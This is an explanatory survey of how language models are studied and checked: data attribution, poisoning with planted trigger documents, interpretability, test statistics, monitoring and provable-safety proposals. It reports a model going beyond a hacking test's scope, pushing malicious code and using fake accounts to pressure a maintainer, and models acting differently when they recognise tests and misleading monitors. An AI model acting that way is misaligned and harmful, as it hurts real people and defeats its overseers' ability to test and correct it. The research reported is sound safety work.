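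This matters for VaultGemma because its guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and the training mix could include the same document up to seven times. A long document can also span several sequences. Removing duplicates helps, but near-duplicate searches miss some copies and paraphrases, so nobody can be sure what $k$ is for a given fact. However, the model could not learn common knowledge if the guarantee protected facts that appear on thousands of pages.

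### Estimating which texts caused an output

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record, but people often want to know which records most affected a particular output. The direct test is to remove a record, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Retraining for each of billions of records is impractical, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions.

Let $L$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise it. Removing example $j$, whose loss is $\ell_j$, means subtracting $\ell_j/n$ from $L$. If the minimum moves to $\theta^*+\Delta$, the slope there must be zero:

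$$\nabla L(\theta^*+\Delta)-\frac1n\nabla \ell_j(\theta^*+\Delta)=0.$$

The slope of $L$ is zero at $\theta^*$, so for a small move it is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of $L$. Treating the slope of $\ell_j$ as constant gives $\Delta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$. The loss $\ell_q$ on some query $q$ therefore changes by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla \ell_q^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j.$$

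A positive value means that removing the example would make the model worse at the query, so the example helped.

The approximation works well for simple models. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and is trained on 100 numbers with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x, so it learns their average, which is 5. Removing the number 105 lowers the average by 100/99, or about 1.01, and the approximation predicts a drop of 1.

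Large networks do not meet the formula's assumptions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the formula requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a network to a minimum, and Cai and colleagues found directions of downward curvature at every checkpoint they examined. The usual fix is to alter $H$ so that it can be inverted, but the result no longer estimates what retraining would do. Retraining also gives a different network if the random starting weights or the order of the data change. $H$ is also far too large to compute. For the smallest GPT-2 it has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries, so practical methods replace it with a much simpler matrix or leave it out.

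### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption of a minimum. They give each training example an adjustable importance $w_i$, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if they remove the example. The whole training run is then one long function of these numbers. By applying the chain rule backwards through every step, they calculate the exact slope of the query's loss $f$ with respect to each $w_i$, and predict

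$$f(w)\approx f(1,\dots,1)+\sum_i (w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The researchers tested this by removing random sets of examples and retraining with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if both put the retrained models in the same order and about 0 if the prediction is no better than chance. For fine-tuning a 2-billion-weight Gemma model with 1% of the examples removed, the correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than chance. The predictions got worse as more data was removed, because the formula is a linear approximation. The formula also requires a training run that responds smoothly to small changes.

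Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by running the backward calculation for a few well-chosen combinations of queries and estimating the individual results from them. The paper tests this method on a language model with 92 million weights.

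Success in fine-tuning does not carry over to training from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a model with 86 million weights that learned arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The values in the backward calculation grew by at least 0.4% per step, which multiplies them by about $10^{53}$ over the run. The largest number in the common 32-bit format is about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2.

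MAGIC worked well over windows of 100 steps, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in a model with 152 million weights. But when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the old one. So a document that caused an output in one training run may not cause it in another.

Results for whole categories of text were more stable. With all worked examples removed from part of its training, the model solved none of 200 new problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of random text was removed. Format may explain part of this effect, since the worked examples had the same layout as the test.

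Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence estimates that need less compute can find the training sentences that gave a model a specific ability. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained with these sentences got right, they measured what share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were among those removed from the other model's data. This share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For reflexives, a standard search formula that only matches words scored 100%.

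A highly ranked sentence from outside the removed set is not always a mistake, since a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Facts were harder to trace, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences coming from the removed set. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

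### Repeated facts and confident predictions

Repetition weakens privacy and also makes attribution harder. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them from the training data may barely change the model, but removing all 50 would keep it from learning the fact. A correct estimate of each document's individual effect would then be close to zero.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution methods find the documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK, a common method, found fell from about 90% to below 10%. For EK-FAC, another common method, it fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that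 resembled the test questions reduced the share TRAK found to almost zero.

Part of the failure comes from the usual loss. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A model that has learned a fact well may give the crucial word a probability $p$ of 0.99, which multiplies that word's gradient by $1-p$, or 0.01. Less predictable but irrelevant words then dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its few most influential tokens. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods. On an existing benchmark of real facts, removing the factor also improved agreement with retraining.

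### Planting documents in the training text

Yu and colleagues knew the right answers because they had planted the documents themselves. Other researchers plant documents at the main stage of training, which lets them measure the effect of known texts without estimating influence. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models, at 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which one model was trained with inserted passages and the other without. The passages represent copyrighted text, private information and test questions. Training on either 100 or 500 billion tokens shows whether models memorise less of the inserted text when the corpus is larger. Further models were trained on the passages only at certain stages, or on paraphrases of them.

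Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100.

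The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must plant a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their percentage when teaching a model to switch languages and when fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

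This is consistent with the idea of dilution. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response, whereas memorising a particular passage may depend more on how often that passage appears relative to other training text. Dilution may also play some role in attacks, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour.

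The experiments establish a roughly constant number of planted documents only for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion weights. If 250 were also enough for a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, like the one behind OLMoTrace, an auditor who read a random million documents would have about a 92% chance of seeing none of the planted ones.

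## Experiments on trained models and observation of systems in use

Researchers who plant documents in a web corpus know only a tiny part of the training data. If they invent the whole corpus, they know every fact in it and every sentence that states it. They can still change the activations of a finished commercial model and see what happens to the answer. Once a system is in use, other people choose the prompts, and researchers can only test samples and watch. This evidence comes from the systems people care about, but it is much harder to tell what caused a result.

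### A corpus of invented people

A model that has memorised a text can't always answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied what determines whether it can. They used invented biographies because web text may already contain the test questions or paraphrases of them. They made up 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence.

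The researchers trained a model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the second group |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| One per person, repeated with its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
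| Five wordings per person, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings per person, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

When the training data contained one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but could rarely answer a question about them. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. Using a larger model, with 682 million weights, and training it on every biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

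To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's details from the model's activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to all of the preceding text, but a question supplies only the person's name. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, the probe was right nearly every time as soon as the person's name appeared.

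No current theorem predicts this result. Both models predict the biographies almost perfectly, so a bound on next-token loss for such text would hardly distinguish them. Besides rewording, mixing the questions into the main training instead of saving them for fine-tuning may also be a remedy. With this change, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person.

### What transferred to larger models

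Allen-Zhu and Li report that another team later confirmed the finding for Llama-7B, which was trained on ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* has also influenced how others study knowledge in language models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar invented biographies, partly because earlier work had found that small models trained on them store and use facts in much the same way as large ones.

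Evidence from a full-size corpus is less direct. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus includes web text that a language model has reworded. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. The model trained with Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tests, compared with 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained with two corpora without rewording. The corpora also differ in their filters, so rewording may explain only part of the gap.

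In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) checked a different set of predictions, about network design. These predictions came from experiments on artificial tasks with models of at most 100 million weights. To test them, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens of web text.

One prediction was that transformers would benefit from "Canon layers", which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the three tokens before it. An earlier test with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens found no clear gain. In the larger runs, even the worst model with these layers had a higher average score than the best one without them. At 8 billion weights, models with the layers needed about 28% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving. A small experiment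 can therefore miss an effect because it is not sensitive enough.

Another prediction was about models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Models read a prompt with five people's birth years scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, then had to give the first person's birth year. Without the extra text, all models were at least 99% accurate. With 2,000 tokens of it, both transformers with 8 billion weights stayed above 97%, while the best fixed-memory model of that size scored 68.2%.

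Theorems show that a fixed memory limits how much text a model can copy, but that limit is unlikely to be the cause here. Each layer's memory held more than a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that these models are slow to learn which information to keep during training.

A third prediction remains untested. The small models had differed in how quickly they learned to combine several facts, but the larger ones did this too poorly to be compared. The test gave the models three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year without letting them write out any reasoning. Guessing scores 33%, and only the 8-billion-weight transformers did clearly better, at about 50%. Larger models may well manage it. Experiments on an invented corpus can show what a kind of network learns from known data,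 but they can't rule out that a commercial model learns the same task in another way.

### Replacing activations

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects an answer. Researchers run a model on two prompts of equal length, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They then rerun the second prompt but overwrite one activation with its value from the first. If $m$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the share of the difference that this restores is

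$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}.$$

For example, if $m$ is 4 for the first prompt, −4 for the second and 2 after patching, the patch restores 75% of the difference. Patching gives direct evidence of cause and effect inside a real model, where there is usually no proof.

The percentages can still mislead. Suppose an answer depends on $\max(a, b)$, and both $a$ and $b$ are 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. Patching either value from the first run into the second restores 100%, so the two shares add to 200%. If researchers start from the first prompt and set only $a$ to 0, nothing changes, and they might wrongly conclude that $a$ plays no part. Testing all combinations would reveal that either value is enough, but a large model has too many combinations to test. A patched run can also contain combinations of activations that no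 ordinary prompt produces.

### Tracing a whole computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the whole route from a prompt to an answer. According to Ladner and Althoff, tracing methods that work on the original network don't yet scale to the largest models. Researchers therefore replace the MLPs with transcoders and trace the modified model.

For a given prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights at the values from the original run. They also add the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's output as a constant, so the modified model gives exactly the original answer. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the researchers draw the largest contributions as a graph. Because they correct the errors separately for each prompt, the matching answer is no evidence that the transcoders are accurate. The certified bounds on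 the transcoders' errors are also still loose. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the tokens it did, because the attention weights are fixed.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the actual model, it answered "Sacramento". This intervention matters more than the graph because it tests the graph's prediction on the actual model.

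Anthropic later got a similar result with a different method, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts. When Claude was asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, it internally represented "France", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When Anthropic replaced this representation with "China", Claude answered with China's currency instead.

Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs left out much of the computation. A convincing account of how the model answers one prompt also doesn't rule out that it computes the answer differently when someone rewords the question.

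### How reliable the feature labels are

Such readings depend on features with meaningful labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a common way of scoring the labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of texts were the ones that activated the feature.

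In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores. The main exception was the smallest models, where random weights gave lower scores. A control that gave the same token a different random vector each time scored close to chance. The scores were probably high because a feature can respond to one particular word even in a network that has learned nothing. The label "activates on the word *river*" would then be accurate but would not show anything about what the model learned in training.

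Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. High label scores are therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare them with scores from a random network.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared. Accurate reconstruction does not show which set is right, because the same vector can be built from different features. For instance, (3, 3) is three times (1, 1), and also three times (1, 0) plus three times (0, 1).

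Even an accurate label may not reveal what a feature does. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic examined cases where Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively, and found that features for security risks were active. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had contributed to reasoning like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

### What a clean test record implies

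Testing a system from outside requires no theory of its internals, and it covers details that proofs often omit, such as rounding. Suppose the system fails with an unknown probability $p$ on each use. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\le\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

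The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate after ten thousand tests without a failure, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to ten failures in a billion uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Test designers often write a few scenarios and generate many variants of each. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 variants each, and all variants of a scenario give the same result, the tests amount to only 100 independent trials. The limit then rises to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

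It also assumes that the tests come from the same input distribution as later use. Suppose a model never fails on short questions but fails on 1% of long tasks. A test of ten thousand short questions would find no failures. If the model is then used a billion times and a tenth of those uses are long tasks, it will fail about a million times, more than three times the supposed limit. In practice, later use differs from the tests because users find new applications, attackers search for prompts that make the model fail, and developers change the model.

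An incident in July 2026 shows how much the type of test matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

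In AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this situation with simulated responses from the outside world. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

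Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. A test made up only of questions would therefore have been falsely reassuring. No current theorem would have predicted this gap between the models' answers and their actions.

### Tests that a model recognises

More tests don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Suppose it never fails in a test it recognises, and it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, regardless of their content. Only the other $n(1-r)$ tests are informative about its behaviour in use, so the limit becomes

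$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

For 10,000 clean tests and $r = 99\%$, this is 3% instead of 0.03%.

$r$ is hard to measure. Researchers can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic used a probe on the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, which put $r$ between 8% and 17%. At 17%, the limit for 10,000 tests would rise only to 0.036%. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations, some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common. Nobody knows how much of the recognition this removed, so the true effect may be larger.

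In AISI's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, which generally led models not to attack. In a larger evaluation with 100 scenarios, they also found that newer Anthropic models recognised tests more often. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement.

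Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model recognises that it is being tested, because some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are not. A failure proves that the model can fail under those conditions, but a model with no failures may only have recognised the test.

### Monitoring systems in use

Monitoring examines what systems do in use, which avoids the need for artificial tests. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it causes harm. But the reasoning can mislead the monitor. Mythos 5's reasoning often justified its attacks on the grounds that the targets were simulated, sometimes only because a software project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed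 a similar incident for this reason. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) adds that several properties monitors depend on are weakening.

Searches of records can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

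Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. If a search detects each incident independently with probability $s$, it finds all four with probability $s^4$. This is 5% when $s$ is about 47%, so the result is compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents. Even this calculation assumes that unknown incidents are no harder to detect than known ones.

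## How researchers weigh proof against experiment

Proofs about language models cover little of what people want to know, and experiments can miss rare failures. Researchers mostly agree on this but disagree about what to do next. Some look for a theory that predicts measurements, even if it proves little. Others try to understand individual networks, and still others would treat the network as untrusted and prove that the systems around it are safe.

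### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think deep learning theory is turning from a branch of mathematics into an empirical science. Networks train and generalize better than classical theory's guarantees can explain. Learning mechanics, the approach they describe, therefore aims for accurate predictions of average behaviour that experiments can test, rather than rigorous worst-case bounds.

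Learning mechanics is inspired by physics. Boyle's law predicts that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, without describing the motion of any molecule. Similarly, learning mechanics would predict a network's loss or sharpness but not every weight. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that described everything in a network to a map the size of the world, which would be of little use. They want a theory that starts from first principles, makes quantitative predictions and has clearly stated limits.

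The derivation of the central flow is not a proof, but the flow closely predicted how strongly a vision transformer's weights would oscillate. An engineer choosing a learning rate needs that accuracy more than a loose guarantee like the generalization bound for the smallest GPT-2, a theorem whose bound is far above such a model's actual loss.

A general theory is possible only if different networks have something in common. As evidence that they do, Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite evidence that the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve, though they acknowledge that this finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

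Some researchers compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics could support interpretability by testing its assumptions. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders rely on both assumptions, but nobody has derived either from the way networks train.

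Sceptics point out that decades of work have not produced a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that large models are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and fast, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They concede that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories, such as the rules for transferring learning rates between models, are already useful. They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly produce a theory of deep learning. Even if it did, people who oversee AI systems would need a theory they can understand.

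*Quick paper review* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expresses more confidence that there will be some theory than that it will be useful. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained already known phenomena. The main exception is learning-rate transfer, which the reviewer thinks people could have discovered through experiments or toy models alone. A more serious limitation for safety is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network runs, so it can't replace an audit of that network.

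One commenter took the theory's weak results as a sign that researchers should study data instead of training. The reviewer replied that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers both data and training.

An average-case theory also provides little information about rare failures. Simon and colleagues expect theirs to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. These could include networks in which someone has deliberately hidden a trigger, which are the ones an auditor most needs the theory for.

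### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers study individual networks, but they disagree about how much they can hope to understand. The ambitious goal is to explain completely how a network produces its behaviour. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from this goal.

The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When an experimenter disables one component, others may partly compensate, which can make the disabled component look unimportant. The behaviours that matter most for safety also often involve long reasoning and many actions, which existing methods handle poorly.

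The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for a goal on future ones. In 2024, it spent much of its time making sparse autoencoders more accurate, but couldn't say how useful a lower error was if it was still above zero. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected a classifier based on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly didn't.

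The same question applies to the certified errors of replacement networks. Ladner and Althoff's method can prove that an error is below a certain number, but nobody knows how small the error must be before an auditor can rely on the features.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

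This shows that researchers can improve a test without understanding most of the network. But the 8% does not bound how often the model misbehaves in use. The true rate could be higher, because the intervention only partly suppressed the recognition. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can have side effects. The team describes ruling these out as a core difficulty.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

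Gao points to progress on finding simpler circuits in models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. These heads had 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and the circuit left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the group did this in new models trained to have very few connections, so the results don't explain an existing model. Gao also acknowledges that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

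A commenter replied that nobody can fully understand a large model because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant details isn't enough to be certain of an answer about the model, because one would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong. Verifiers face the same difficulty when they have to rule out every harmful combination of small errors.

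*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more optimistic, arguing that networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them. This is only partly true, since people design the architecture and training procedure but not the weights. But researchers can record and change every value in a network, which biologists can't do with an animal.

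Other critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it discourages basic science. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical uses of their theories, let alone within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind team claims only that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more by testing ideas on safety-relevant tasks, not that ambitious work should stop.

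Another proposal, from *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), is to train AI systems specifically to interpret other networks, as "superhuman interpretability assistants". Such an assistant could examine far more of a network than a person could, but someone would have to check its explanations. A small program can check a proof, but no comparable program exists for checking whether an ordinary-language explanation of a network is complete.

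### ARC's alternative to human understanding

ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because people don't need to understand its explanations as long as an algorithm can use them.

ARC wants to use its mechanistic estimates in training. Let $M$ be the model and let $C$ be a detector that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, the probability of a catastrophe is

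$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[C(M(x))].$$

Developers would search for distributions that raise the estimated probability of catastrophe while training the model to lower it. If random samples contain no catastrophe, training can't use them to reduce the risk, but an estimate deduced from the weights could still distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion. ARC accepts that finding the explanation behind such an estimate might take as much computation as training the model, which would double the total computation.

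Even with better estimates, the plan could fail if the model is more capable than the detector, because the model may find catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts. ARC hopes to notice when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but ARC's researcher writes that nobody has stated this hope as a precise conjecture. The researcher also thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to. ARC would therefore still need something close to a specification of good behaviour.

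In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" on the core difficulties of alignment. The agenda is still far from succeeding, since ARC has not managed to explain a trained network with 432 weights. ARC argues that other researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

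### Guaranteed safe AI

All these approaches try to learn about the network itself. Guaranteed safe AI would instead prove properties of the network's outputs or of the machines around it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a version of this idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. "Verifier" here has a wider sense than a program that analyses a network.

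For example, suppose an AI system controls the pump of an open water tank that is 10 metres deep and must never overflow. The world model assumes that the drain always removes water at least as fast as rain adds it. If $h_t$ is the water level after $t$ minutes, and the pump adds $u_t$ metres in the next minute, then

$$h_{t+1} \le h_t + u_t.$$

A small program reads the level and lets the pump run only if $h_t + u_t \le 10$. If the level starts at or below 10 metres, it can never rise above 10. The proof holds whatever the AI system proposes, so nobody has to inspect the system's weights. But the tank can still overflow if a storm overwhelms the drain or the sensor reads too low.

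The same idea works for software. An untrusted AI system writes a program and a proof that it has a certain property. A simple, trusted checker reads the proof and rejects the program if any step is wrong. Supporters hope to extend this to physical devices, such as AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area, or DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

### Modelling the physical world

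Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and nobody has a description of the physical world that is both complete and usable. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

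The problem is worse in biology. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take days or years to cause harm. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its initial state. Proving that a chatbot's answer is harmless might require predicting how readers will use it, since even an authentic photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

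Supporters reply that these examples set too high a standard. If a DNA synthesiser won't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, its designers only have to prove that it compares each order with the list correctly, which doesn't require a model of the human body. This is a much more realistic goal, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass.

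Omohundro argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He adds that physicists know the laws that govern everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has its own mathematical models. However, engineers usually derive only part of these models from fundamental laws. They fill the gaps with measurements and add safety margins for what the models leave out, which is good engineering but isn't a proof about the world.

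Even a purely digital world can be hard to specify. A programmer can prove that a program never reads outside its own memory. It is harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, because the world model would have to include all the other software the program might contact. Omohundro's main aim is more limited. He wants to protect infrastructure, for instance by preventing attackers from stealing encryption keys. But protecting existing infrastructure wouldn't stop an AI system that built its own elsewhere.

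The guarantees are therefore most convincing when people have designed both the system and its immediate surroundings, and weakest for harms that depend on biology or on how people react.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to be the largest test of these ideas. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", much like the program that controls the pump.

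The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed and moved £18 million to mathematical tools that any AI system could use.

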